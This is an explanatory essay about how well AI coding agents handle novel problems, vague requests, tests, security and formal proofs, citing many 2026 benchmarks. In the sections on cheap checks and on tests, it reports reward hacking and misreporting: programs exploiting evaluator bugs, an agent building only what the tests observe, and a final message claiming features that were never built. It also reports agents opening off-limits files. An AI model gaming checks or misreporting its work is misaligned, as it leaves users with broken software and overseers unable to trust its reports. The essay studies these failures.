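### Do models invent methods or recombine them?

If models only map known descriptions to known code, as the recall claim holds, they should fail when the solution is new. The matrix result contradicts this, because no one had published the 48-multiplication method for a model to recall. A numerical search found the method, but only after a language model had improved the search program, and it is unclear how a model that only recalls code could have made that improvement. The contest results are also evidence against the recall claim, because the problems were new and the AtCoder finalists, who know the standard techniques extremely well, could not solve two of them in the time available.

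A more careful sceptic can accept all this and reply that models recombine known methods. That is true of Problem C. Dynamic programming, the minimax theorem and searching for the minimum of a convex function were all familiar, and Gemini's contribution was to combine them.

But choosing techniques and fitting them together is a large part of what programmers mean by design. If it doesn't count as finding a method, then most human contest winners don't find methods either. Even Strassen's method consists only of additions, subtractions and multiplications, so almost any method is a recombination if the pieces are small enough. The objection is meaningful only if its supporters say in advance how large the pieces are.

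If models can only recombine named techniques, such as simulated annealing, they should fail whenever a problem requires a technique that was missing from their training data. Researchers could test this by training a model only on texts from before a technique was published, then giving it a problem that cannot be solved efficiently without that technique. If the model came up with the technique, recombination of named techniques could not explain its success. The experiment would be expensive, and it would be hard to exclude the technique from the training data, because important ideas often appear in other fields under other names before anyone calls them techniques.

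Researchers can also look for the origin of a single step. Pelleriti and colleagues ran the prompts behind some of the improvements ten more times, with the same model and with others. If a model makes the same improvement almost every time, the idea was probably available to it from the start. An improvement that rarely recurs depended more on luck and persistence. But these reruns measure how hard a step was for the model, and a step that rarely recurs may still be an old idea.

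These tests are at least as hard to apply to people. Nobody can remove a technique from a programmer's memory, and people often cannot say where an idea came from. ALE-Agent and yosupo both decided to rebuild large parts of their plans, so if the agent's decision was mere recombination, yosupo's was too. The agent's decision is easier to examine because it left a complete log.

When a problem comes with a precise goal and a reliable way to check solutions, models can often work out the method themselves. In the contests of 2026, they did so better than the best human competitors. That is enough for the translation view, though neither the contests nor the score-guided searches settle whether models can produce ideas as deep as the best human ones.

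### The need for a cheap and reliable check

All these successes depended on a check that a computer could run many times with little computation. A contest judge runs each submission on prepared inputs. To verify a method for multiplying matrices, a computer can multiply out the formulas and compare the result with the definition. The check doesn't have to contain the solution, and it can be simple even when the solution took decades to find.

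A search can also produce programs that score well by exploiting a weakness in the check. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* reports that AlphaEvolve's programs sometimes raised their scores by returning an unexpected type of data that the evaluator mishandled. In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, a system called Vesper uses a second agent to review high-scoring programs and reject those that exploit the scoring function.

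A score can also be accurate but incomplete. *Agentic Architect* (2026) applies this kind of search to processor design and argues that the field suits it because engineers already have detailed simulators and standard benchmarks. But a search that rewarded only speed could favour designs that take up too much area or use too much power, so the system limits both.

Some software work fits these conditions well. The goal of the encryption project that adapted AlphaEvolve was faster code for calculating with data without decrypting it. A computer can measure the code's speed and compare the decrypted results with the correct ones. The same is true of much work on compilers, scheduling, compression and database queries, where engineers already measure what they want to improve.

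For other work, checking a solution takes too long. A company may only learn after months whether a new design for its billing system has reduced complaints. If each trial took even one day, the 100 rounds of search in each of Pelleriti and colleagues' runs would take more than three months, one after another. A simulation can shorten the wait, but the search then optimizes for the simulation, and somebody has to make sure that it resembles the real system.

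Many everyday requests come with no score for comparing solutions. A shop manager who asks for a more convenient way to manage the mailing list can recognize a good solution, but would not want to judge 4,773 candidates. No survey establishes what share of engineering work is like this. The share can change, because a team can make some of that work checkable by writing tests or building simulators. Doing so takes effort and judgement, and the team must already know what the program should do.

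## What happens when the request is vague or incomplete?

In the contests and searches described in the previous section, someone had already defined what a correct program must do. Requests for everyday software rarely define this fully. A request is underspecified if several different programs would satisfy it but the requester wants only some of them.

### What a one-line request leaves open

Many programming languages let programmers take a slice of a list or a piece of text by giving two positions. Positions count from zero and the slice stops just before the second one, so `"abcdef"[1:5]` gives "bcde". *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* quotes a task that asks an agent to add a third component to slices in ABS, a small programming language, so that people can write `value[start:end:step]`. With a step of 2 the slice takes every second item, and `"abcdef"[1:5:2]` gives "bd". The request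 leaves at least six choices open:

- A step of zero could cause an error or return nothing.
- A negative step could read the text backwards or cause an error.
- If the programmer leaves out the start and the step is negative, the slice could begin at either end.
- If a position lies beyond the end of the text, the program could stop at the last item or report an error.
- A step of 1.5 could cause an error or get rounded.
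- A position in a text could refer to a character or to a byte. Computers often store "é" as two bytes, so a program that counts bytes could cut the letter in half.

Suppose a request leaves six choices open, and an agent has a 90 percent chance of guessing each one as the requester intended. If the guesses are independent, the agent gets all six right with probability 0.9⁶, or about 53 percent. With twenty choices, the probability falls to about 12 percent.

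In practice, these guesses are not independent. Python has the same notation and settles all six choices, so an agent that copies Python will get all six right for a requester who had Python in mind. If nine in ten requesters want Python's behaviour, copying it succeeds 90 percent of the time. The existing code also helps, because ABS already has two-component slices and must handle out-of-range positions somehow. An agent can look up conventions and existing behaviour, but it can only find out by asking whether this requester wants a zero step to return nothing.

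The slice task comes from DeepSWE, a benchmark from the company Datacurve. According to Epoch AI, it has 113 original tasks in 91 open-source projects, and its hand-written checks test what the program does rather than how the agent wrote it. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that the prompts average 2,158 characters, less than half the length of those in the older SWE-Bench Pro, while the solutions need about five times as much code. In June 2026 GPT-5.5 led by solving 70 percent of the tasks and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 58 percent, but newer models have since overtaken both.

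A 2,000-character prompt could include many of the missing details, though, and the full text of the slice task may well specify some of the six choices. DeepSWE is better evidence that agents can build a lot from a fairly short description than that they can handle a vague one.

### Requests written like chat messages

Snorkel AI built *Senior SWE-Bench* (2026) with researchers at Princeton and the University of Wisconsin–Madison, using real changes to 12 open-source projects. Its typical request is less than a third as long as one in SWE-Bench Pro. In one request, an engineer complains that a database backlog keeps growing until someone restarts the system, and asks the agent to find out why.

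Code written for an open-ended request is hard to score. In one of Snorkel AI's tasks, an agent has to add support for multi-step tasks to Harbor, a program for running AI evaluations. The developer who originally added this feature had Harbor look for a folder called `steps`. The name `phases` would have worked just as well, but a test written in advance to expect `steps` would reject it. Snorkel AI therefore has another agent read each submitted feature and write tests that fit it, following an expert's instructions.

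Henry Ehrenberg, who leads the project, also had to decide which unstated requirements an agent should be expected to meet. He thinks it is fair to fail an agent for ignoring an established practice in the codebase that affects how the program works, such as using the existing login system, or for making a choice no engineer would defend, such as sending 20 million items in a single reply. He does not think it is fair to fail an agent over the name of a folder.

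The benchmark reports two solve rates. A basic solve only has to behave correctly. A "tasteful" solve must also meet design preferences that the request mostly leaves unstated, such as avoiding unnecessary code and following the project's conventions. Two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, compare the code with an expert's solution, and Snorkel AI averages their scores. The threshold is low, and Ehrenberg compares it to getting anything better than a D.

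The July percentages below come from *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026), and the November percentages come from the benchmark's leaderboard.

| Model | Basic, 7 July | Tasteful, 7 July | Basic, November | Tasteful, November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56.8 | 15.9 | 52.6 | 29.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 46.5 | 29.1 | 53.7 | 34.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | – | 62.1 | 34.7 |
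| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 60.0 | 36.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | – | 61.8 | 39.3 |

In early July, GPT-5.5 produced more working solutions than Fable 5, but only about half as many solutions that also passed the taste checks. More than a third of the working solutions from even the current leader, Opus 5.5, fail those checks.

The scores for taste are shaky, however. GPT-5.5's score rose from 15.9 to 29.5 percent within July, though the model was the same. *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reports that the benchmark had switched to three trials per model, two judges instead of one, and 95 scored tasks instead of 88. The second judge lowered scores slightly, and the seven extra tasks could have raised GPT-5.5 to 22 percent at most. The rest of the rise must have another cause, perhaps a different effort setting or chance, so I would not read much into a gap of two or three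 points between models.

Each task also has a guided version, which gives the agent much more information without revealing the solution. In July, no agent produced a tasteful solution for about half of the tasks, but agents solved all but about five in the guided version. This suggests that many failures came from missing knowledge rather than an inability to write the code. But the guidance mixes hints about the method with facts about what the requester wants, so it is unclear which of the two helped.

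### How much do answers recover?

Benchmark designers used to treat vague requests as a defect. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* gives underspecified bug reports as one reason for replacing the original SWE-bench with a cleaned-up subset. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) then deliberately made the requests in that subset vague to test whether agents notice missing information, ask for it and use the answer.

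The clearest measurement so far comes from Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*. They built 100 tasks from real jobs on Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work, each of which had paid at least $4,000. The agent receives an incomplete request and may question a simulated client, a model that has the complete requirements but reveals only what the agent asks about. The finished software must pass every test. Two smaller models did the same tasks under four conditions, with these solve rates in percent:

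| Model | No questions | Questions before coding | Questions before and during coding | Full requirements from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6 | 49 | 26 | 75 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5 | 39 | 13 | 71 |

When the request was incomplete, asking questions before coding recovered 62 percent of what Luna lost and 52 percent of what GLM lost. Stronger models did better with questions, led by GPT-6 Astra at 67 percent and Claude Opus 5 at 63 percent.

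The arithmetic of the slice example applies here too. Each task has about five separate requirements. Luna met 37.5 percent of them without asking questions, 82.7 percent when it asked, and 93.2 percent when given all the information. If the requirements were independent, it would finish about 1, 39 and 70 percent of the tasks, slightly below the actual results. Modest gaps in what an agent knows therefore greatly reduce the share of tasks it finishes.

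Most of the remaining gap seems to come from questions the agents never asked. By the time they ended the conversation, the client had fully explained only 34 to 54 percent of the hidden requirements, depending on the model. The agents described these requirements wrongly only 3 to 6 percent of the time. They filled in much of the rest from partial answers and the files they had. Astra, for example, met 88.5 percent of all requirements.

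Surprisingly, agents did much worse when they could also ask questions while coding. Li and colleagues suggest that the agents confused old assumptions with new answers, which fits the fact that they understood the requirements less well at the end. This is a problem for Brooker's argument that conversation resolves the ambiguity of prose, at least when the conversation happens during the work. But the test covered only two small models, and the simulated client had a complete list of requirements from the beginning, which real clients often lack. In the Upwork conversations that the tasks were based on, nearly a third of the requirements missing from the first request came up after the first quarter of the exchange. Some clients may discover what they want only when they see a first version, and early questions would not help them.

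### Do agents ask without being told to?

The instructions in SWE-Clar told the agents to ask. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, recorded what agents do without that instruction. They took 48 computer tasks, such as setting folder permissions or writing a report from a log, and made six incomplete versions of each. They ran five models in four harnesses, for 20,160 runs in total. With full information, the agents succeeded 76.5 percent of the time. The next table gives their success rates when one kind of information was vague or missing.

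| Information affected | Vague | Absent |
|---|---|---|
| The goal | 25.0 | 12.5 |
| Context, such as which files to use | 27.8 | 19.4 |
| Constraints on what the agent may do | 33.7 | 0.0 |

The score is zero because agents broke a rule every time when the constraints were left out, for example by opening a file that was off limits, even though they still completed 77.5 percent of the tasks. This is a harsh way to score them, since nobody had told them the rule. The danger is still real, because the result looks finished and the requester may not notice the violation.

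Agents asked for clarification in only 9 to 11 percent of the runs with incomplete requests in three of the four harnesses (the software around the model), and in 27 percent in the fourth. The choice of harness affected the rate more than the choice of model did, so the rate should be fairly easy to change.

Nobody answered the agents' questions in this experiment, so Huang and colleagues estimated the benefit of asking by assuming that every agent that asked would then have done as well as with full information. On that generous assumption, success would rise from 12.5 to 36.6 percent when the goal was missing, but only from 0 to 3.2 percent when constraints were missing. Agents have an obvious reason to ask about a missing goal, but not about a rule they have never heard of.

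*Asking What Matters* (2026) examined 700 underspecified software tasks and found that results often levelled off or got worse as agents asked more questions, partly because the answers added irrelevant material. Success was more closely associated with details of the error users had seen than with general statements of the goal.

*CONTRA* (2026) describes a way to choose which questions to ask. For each candidate question, the system takes two plausible answers, writes programs for both and runs them on the same inputs. It keeps the question only if the programs consistently behave differently. For the slice request, it would keep a question about negative steps and drop one about what to call a variable. This method can remove pointless questions, but it cannot add useful ones that the model did not generate.

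### Missing information or poor wording?

Beginning programmers often fail to get working code from a model. *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other* (Nguyen, Babe and colleagues, 2024) reports a study of 120 students who had taken one programming course. The students saw examples of what a function should return and described the function in English. A model wrote code from each description, and the software told the students whether the code passed its tests. The students struggled even though the problems were at their level and they did not have to judge the code. Many blamed their lack of technical vocabulary.

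*Substance Beats Style* (Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested that explanation on 1,749 of the students' prompts. In one problem, the function had to add up a grocery bill and apply sales tax. A student correctly explained how to calculate the total, but the program returned 15.4401 where the example showed 15.44. The student added a sentence about rounding to two decimal places, and the next program passed.

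The researchers listed the pieces of information each problem required, such as the rounding rule. Students' final prompts succeeded 90 percent of the time when they contained all of them and 29 percent of the time when at least one was missing. The original model dates from before 2023, but a version of GPT-4o showed the same pattern, succeeding 86 percent of the time with complete prompts and 46 percent with incomplete ones.

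Researchers tested the effect of wording separately by swapping technical terms in students' prompts and leaving everything else unchanged. Replacing a student's unusual term with the standard one did not reliably improve the results. Replacing a standard term with an unusual one sometimes made them worse, mostly when the new word meant something else to a programmer, such as "print" in place of "return". Students who got stuck often kept rephrasing a prompt that lacked a necessary fact.

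The figures of 90 and 29 percent probably overstate the effect, because the researchers based their lists partly on what successful prompts contained. The experiment on wording does not have this weakness. Failed tests also showed the students that something was missing, an advantage most requesters lack. A shop manager who never tries two spellings of the same address would not find out that the program treats the two versions as different people.

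### Does more precision always help?

If missing information is the problem, a specification in formal logic should be the best possible request. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *VeriContest* with 1,006 programming contest problems. Ten models wrote Rust programs from the usual prose description, from a formal specification, or from both. The specifications were in the notation of Verus, a tool that checks proofs about Rust programs. The table shows the percentage of problems that five of the models solved in one attempt.

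| Model | Prose | Formal specification | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.5 | 77.4 | 84.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.4 | 77.2 | 80.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1 | 80.6 | 89.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 |
| Qwen 3.6 | 82.5 | 43.9 | 51.6 |

All ten models did worst with the formal specification alone and best with prose alone. Adding an exact specification to a description that Opus 4.7 already handled well lowered its score by almost 15 points.

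Xie and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which contain many prose problems with solutions but few formal specifications paired with code. A common mistake supports this explanation. Verus specifications use a type called `int`, for whole numbers of any size, that exists only for the proof checker. Models copied it into the program itself, causing a syntax error even when their algorithm was right. An agent that could run the compiler would see this error immediately and could fix it, so the penalty is probably smaller in everyday use. The models tested also date from spring 2026.

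Formal specifications can be incomplete too. One problem asks for the first and last position of a number in a sorted list, or −1 twice if the number is absent. An early version of its specification also accepted −9 and −8. The researchers found 60 such gaps by running wrong answers against their specifications, which experts had already reviewed.

In these results, the models behaved more like human translators than like compilers. Human translators work best between languages they have often seen side by side, whereas a compiler needs an exact source, and exactness never makes its job harder. Familiarity with the particular problems, which come from public websites, may also have helped. But it cannot fully explain the results, because the models did worse when they received both descriptions, even though they still had the familiar prose.

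The results are also consistent with the finding that wording hardly mattered for the students, who all wrote ordinary English. Dijkstra valued formal notation because it stops people from writing nonsense without noticing, and it may still help requesters in that way. But with the models of early 2026, stating the missing rule in a plain sentence, as the student did with the rounding, was more likely to work than restating the whole request in logic.

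## Does passing the tests show that the code is correct?

Bun's port passed its whole test suite with 19 regressions still in it. Most programs accept far more inputs than anyone could test. This function should determine whether a year is a leap year:

```python
def is_leap_year(year):
    return year % 4 == 0
```

Suppose a function treats every year divisible by 4 as a leap year, and the tests check that 1996, 2000 and 2024 are leap years and that 2023 is not. The function passes all four tests, but it is wrong about 1900 and 2100, because a year that ends in 00 is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. The test for 2000 can't catch this error, even though it seems to cover the exception, because 2000 is a leap year under both the wrong rule and the right one.

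The function gives the wrong answer for three years in every 400. A test with a randomly chosen year has a 0.75 percent chance of exposing the mistake, so a tester would need about 92 such tests for an even chance of finding it. Someone who knows the rule needs only one test, with the year 1900. The choice of tests can therefore matter much more than their number.

Trying every input is rarely possible. A function that adds two whole numbers of the usual 64-bit size has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs. A computer that checked a billion of them per second would need about 10²² years.

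### A perfect score without the library

Tests can also cover the right inputs but run the wrong code. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked two coding agents to port a table to Angular from Fluent UI, Microsoft's collection of ready-made parts for web pages. The original is about 5,800 lines of code and uses React, a different framework. Users can sort the table, select rows, resize columns and move around with the keyboard. The agents were told to write a reusable library, a set of parts that other programmers can put into their own web pages.

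The 222 tests click and type in a web browser, so they need a page that displays the table. To run the tests, agents had to build a demo page themselves. The tests could not detect whether the code that sorted the table was in the library or in the demo.

Both agents were versions of GitHub's Copilot command-line tool, one running Claude Opus 4.7 and the other GPT-5.5. They could read the React code throughout. Each agent did the task three times under each of three conditions, which makes 18 runs:

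- The agent had no access to the tests.
- The agent could run the tests as often as it liked and see which ones failed, but not read their code. Its instructions described the tests as "a development aid, not as the goal".
- The agent could run the tests, but the instructions left out that warning and some of the other guidance.

The researchers then read the code to check whether the demo used the library for sorting, selection, resizing and keyboard navigation. The last column of the table counts how many of these four features the demo implemented without the library in each run.

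| Agent | Access to the tests | Scores out of 222 | Parts the demo handled by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | None | 177, 165, 189 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Claude | With the warning | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Claude | Without the warning | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 1, 3 |
| GPT | None | 148, 166, 173 | 0, 0, 0 |
| GPT | With the warning | 221, 222, 161 | 3, 3, 0 |
| GPT | Without the warning | 222, 221, 221 | 3, 4, 3 |

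Without the tests, the agents built real but incomplete libraries, and the researchers wrote the demos for those runs. With access to the tests, agents scored 221 or 222 in 11 of 12 runs, and in the other run the GPT agent never ran the tests. But in seven of the 12 runs, the demo included code for parts that belonged in the library. In 12 cases the library had its own version of the part, which the demo never used, and in eight cases it had no working version. A programmer who imported one of these libraries might get a table that could not be sorted, despite the nearly perfect score.

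To confirm this, Ma and colleagues disabled parts of the libraries and ran the tests again. In one GPT run, they replaced the library's code for resizing columns with code that did nothing, and all 29 resizing tests still passed. When they made the same change in a Claude run where the demo used the library, 12 of the 29 tests failed. Disabling any of the 12 unused parts left the results unchanged, but tests failed each time they disabled one of three parts that the demos used.

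The GPT agent bypassed its library in five of six runs with access to the tests, including two with the warning. In one run it planned to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe". In another, it submitted a single file of 1,758 lines with no library, but its final message listed sorting, selection and resizing among the parts it had built. The Claude agent bypassed its library in two of six runs with access, both without the warning. Even when its library was sound, it skipped other work that the tests did not reward. It wrote unit tests and the file needed to publish the library in all three runs without access, but wrote neither in the six runs with access.

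The experiment covered one task and two agents, with three runs per condition, so it cannot show how common the problem is. The tests also helped a lot, since no library built without them scored above 189. The obvious fix is to run the tests on a demo that the agent does not control and that has to use the library. Reinforcement learning that rewards passing tests may encourage agents to build only what the tests can check, but the experiment did not examine how the models were trained.

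### Can agents write tests that find mistakes?

Somebody has to write the tests, and new software has no original program to compare with. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) measures how well agents can write tests. The benchmark contains 165 command-line programs from ProgramBench, each with a detailed English specification, typically about 5,600 words long. The agent sees only the specification and has to write a complete test suite.

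The original program should pass the agent's tests, so the researchers discard any test it fails. They then run the remaining tests on faulty copies of the program, an average of 74 per program, each with one planted fault that breaks a single requirement. A strong test suite makes every faulty copy fail at least one test. In a separate trial, the same agents wrote the program itself from the same specification. The table gives averages in percent.

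| Model | Planted faults its tests caught | Its tests that the original passed | Reference tests its own program passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5 | 96.1 | 91.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1 | 94.3 | 92.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.9 | 88.2 | 86.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7 | 94.4 | 86.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.6 | 78.1 | 66.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.3 | 74.1 | 65.4 |

The best agent's tests missed nearly half of the faults, although almost all of its tests were valid and its own program passed most of the reference tests. One of the programs, ast-grep, searches code for patterns and must accept several files at once. One faulty copy ignored every file after the first. Opus 5 caught this fault because it had written a test with two files, while GPT-5.6 Sol had tested with only one.

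Opus 5 also missed faults because it checked results too loosely. A faulty copy of ast-grep produced a script for the command-line shell Zsh when it should have produced one for another shell, Elvish. The test only checked that the script was long and mentioned the right commands, so the wrong script passed.

A better understanding of the programs would probably not have helped Sol much. When it could also run the original program, the share of its tests that were valid rose from 94.4 to 98.4 percent, but the share of faults it caught rose only from 37.7 to 38.1 percent. Its test suites were too small, with about a fifth as many tests as the reference suites. More reasoning effort did help, raising Sol's score from 31.3 percent at its lowest reasoning setting to 46.5 percent at a high one, for about five times the cost.

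The agents would probably score higher on ordinary bugs. The researchers deliberately made the faults narrow, and for 73 percent of them, only one of the several hundred reference tests in a typical suite detects the fault. Real mistakes often break several things at once. On the other hand, the specifications were much better than most developers get. On 30 programs, replacing the specifications with the projects' own documentation lowered Sol's score from 25.5 to 4 percent.

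Weak tests are a bigger problem when the same model writes both the code and the tests. A model that treats every fourth year as a leap year may write the faulty function above and a test that expects 1900 to be a leap year. The test passes and seems to confirm the mistake. Suppose a program has 20 faults, and its tests catch 55 percent of the faults they could in principle detect. Nine faults would remain if the tests could detect all 20, but 14 or 15 would remain if half of the faults came from errors repeated in the tests.

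*TestSuiteBench* does not measure this overlap, because its faults were planted rather than the models' own. It does show that adding a second model catches few additional faults. Opus 5, Sol and Gemini together caught 59 percent of the faults, compared with 54 percent for Opus 5 alone across all the programs. A second model might be more useful against shared misunderstandings, but only if it doesn't misread the specification in the same way.

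Asking an agent to review the code does not reliably catch the mistakes that tests miss, either. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave agents chains of twenty requests from the histories of real projects, so that mistakes in early requests could affect later ones. Agents that could complete most of the requests individually completed only about half of the chains. Agent code that had passed verification was nearly as good a basis for further work as human code. The agents did worse on chains because of mistakes they had not noticed, and when asked to review code they could "barely tell right from wrong".

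Code can have defects that neither the request nor the tests cover. In *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (2026), agents running 11 models completed 60.7 percent of their tasks on average, but anticipated only 14.8 percent of related defects that the tasks did not mention. This is a demanding standard, because the projects' maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, discovered those defects only later. Agents could also easily inflate their scores by adding unnecessary safeguards everywhere, because the scoring does not penalize this.

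### Would maintainers accept the code?

METR has twice compared test results with human review. In its *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. It passed the original developers' tests in 38 percent of its attempts. METR then reviewed 15 of its pull requests, including four that had passed, and judged that none was ready to merge.

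All four pull requests that passed the tests lacked adequate tests of their own. Three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and one did not work properly. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each of them, while the original developers had spent an average of 1.3 hours on the tasks. By that estimate, the agent had saved a good deal of work, but its code still needed fixing.

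In a larger follow-up, METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three Python projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests for those projects, 265 of which had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written the code. They also reviewed 47 human-written solutions that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68 percent of them.

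Because the maintainers rejected nearly a third of the human-written code that had once been accepted, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by the human rate of 68 percent. If maintainers accept 34 percent of a model's solutions, its adjusted score is 50 percent. Even after this adjustment, about half of the AI solutions that passed the tests would not have been merged. Maintainers rejected some for style or for not meeting project standards. Others did not solve the problem or broke something else, and the tests should ideally have caught these failures.

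Neither study shows that agents cannot meet the maintainers' standards. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their code after a review. The newest model in the follow-up was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is now more than a year old. More recent models still have the problem to some degree, as their taste scores on Senior SWE-Bench show.

Tests can also reject good code, as a test of Harbor's folder name would. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* traces such rejections to tests that developers wrote to check one particular change. METR had maintainers review 31 failed solutions to 27 problems and found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid solution. At least in those three projects, the tests were much more often too lenient than too strict.

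### What goes wrong in practice?

Benchmarks test for the mistakes their designers thought of. Tufano, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Code Issues*, instead collected mistakes that developers noticed in their own work and blamed on AI. Their sources were 230 corrections on GitHub whose descriptions mention an AI tool's mistake, 453 exchanges from conversations with ChatGPT, and interviews with 20 people who use AI coding tools. They sorted the mistakes into 87 types in eight groups.

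The largest group, 39 percent of the cases, is programs that run but do the wrong thing. In one case, Copilot updated a script to download a newer version of OpenSSL, an encryption library. Copilot also replaced the fingerprint used to verify the downloaded file with an invented one, so the script would have downloaded the right file and then rejected it. In another case, Copilot alphabetized the options of a poll, which nobody had asked for.

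Other programs lacked a feature, sometimes one the model had already written. A developer working in F# asked ChatGPT to add a method, which it did correctly. When the developer then asked it to extend the code to more types of data, the new version no longer contained the method.

Another quarter of the cases are errors that a compiler or similar tool can detect, such as wrong file names, broken syntax and calls to functions that don't exist. About 12 percent involve code that works but is hard to read or maintain. The remaining groups cover user interfaces, configuration, testing, performance and documentation.

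These percentages are not error rates, because nobody counted how much AI-written code had no problems. They also depend on where the researchers looked. They found 54 cases of the model choosing a fundamentally wrong method in the conversations, but only seven in the corrections on GitHub. Tufano and colleagues suggest that developers rarely save a program whose overall logic is visibly wrong. A study of finished code alone would therefore miss many of the worst mistakes, because a person has already removed them.

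The corrections date from January 2022 to October 2025, and many of the conversations involved a chatbot that could not run code. Current coding agents see compiler errors and can fix them, so the code they deliver probably contains fewer of these mistakes. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) examined statements that agents made while they worked. Only about one in nine of the false statements referred to a wrong or nonexistent object, such as an invented function. The agents usually named the right functions and files but misunderstood what that code did. They were wrong in 13.5 percent of their claims about how existing code works and 14.7 percent of those about what their own changes would do, but in only 5.5 percent of those about the task. These misunderstandings are harder to spot than an invented name because everything the agent mentions exists.

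Developers' requests also cause many of the problems. Tufano and colleagues identified a cause for 186 of the problems, and 70 of those came from what the developer had written, mostly incomplete or ambiguous requirements. The other 116 came from the model, which had, for instance, lost track of a long conversation, invented a function or ignored an instruction. Tests based on wrong or incomplete requirements will have the same flaws as the program.

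### Working code with security holes

Tests are especially weak evidence of security because they usually check that a program does what it should, not whether it also does things an attacker could exploit. Suppose an online shop displays order 1234 at a web address that ends in that number. A test logs in as the customer who placed the order and checks that the right order appears. If the program never checks who is logged in, the test still passes, but the customer can read a stranger's order by changing the number to 1235.

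The best-known early study of security in generated code is *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021), in which Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues had GitHub Copilot complete code in 89 situations where security mistakes were likely. About 40 percent of the 1,689 resulting programs were vulnerable. In *BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025), models wrote the server side of web applications for 392 tasks, and the researchers tested whether each program worked and then attacked it. OpenAI's o1, the best model, produced working programs for 62 percent of the tasks. On average, the attacks succeeded against about half of each model's working programs.

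Both studies tested models that are now far out of date, so their percentages do not show how often current agents write insecure code. The *BaxBench* result still shows that passing a test suite is weak evidence of security, because every program in that half had passed.

A vulnerability figure for generated code also needs a comparison with other software, which is far from secure. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had used Claude models to search open-source code and had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 projects, but it knew of fixes for only 629. The search covered open-source software in general and did not compare human-written code with generated code. It does show that conventional testing had left thousands of vulnerabilities in code that people already use.

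### Proving that code is correct

A mathematical proof can cover every input at once. Somebody first writes the specification in formal logic. For the leap year function, it could be:

```text
for every year y, is_leap_year(y) is true exactly when
    y is divisible by 4, and
    y is either not divisible by 100 or divisible by 400
```

A person or a model then writes a proof that the program meets the specification, and a proof checker verifies each step. No such proof exists for the function at the start of this section, because the function violates the specification for the year 1900. A proof for the corrected function covers every year, including those nobody thought to test.

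Until recently, proofs took too much work for most software. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) gives two examples. The proof for CompCert, a compiler for the language C, took about three person-years. The proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took about twenty person-years and 200,000 lines.

Language models can now write such proofs on a much larger scale. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. All of them come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes software, running it on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) reports that the proofs are about the compiled code, so a compiler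 error cannot invalidate them.

OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, explains that the researchers automatically converted each library's fuzzing tests into formal specifications, so the project did not need new ones. A fuzzing test runs a library on many inputs and checks whether it crashes. Claude instead had to prove that no input could cause a failure. It found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared corrections for them. One bug, in the widely used XML-reading library libexpat, meant that certain inputs could make the program write past the end of its memory.

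EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that a program started at any of 239 chosen entry points, with any input under 64 megabytes, will exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so no amount of testing could establish this.

The guarantee does not cover larger inputs, programs that do several things at once, or parts of a library that cannot be reached from the chosen entry points. It applies to a mathematical model of Linux and of RISC-V, a type of processor that few ordinary computers use. The same library compiled for a typical laptop consists of different instructions and would need its own proof. In some cases, the proof applies only to a version in which Claude had first repaired a bug, so users of the old version do not benefit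 until they update.

A program can run without crashing and still give wrong answers. The faulty leap year function never crashes, so it would satisfy this kind of specification. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls such mistakes logic bugs and notes that they rarely trigger the failures automated tools look for. To find one, a person or a model has to know what the program should have done. Anthropic tried four ways of using language models to search for logic bugs, and the simplest method worked best.

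Proofs can rule out logic bugs too if the specification describes the right results. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, conforms to RFC 1950, the public standard for its data format. Agents can write the program and the proof together. *Who watches the watchers* describes lean-zip, another version of zlib, which ten agents built and proved in Lean, a language for both programs and proofs.

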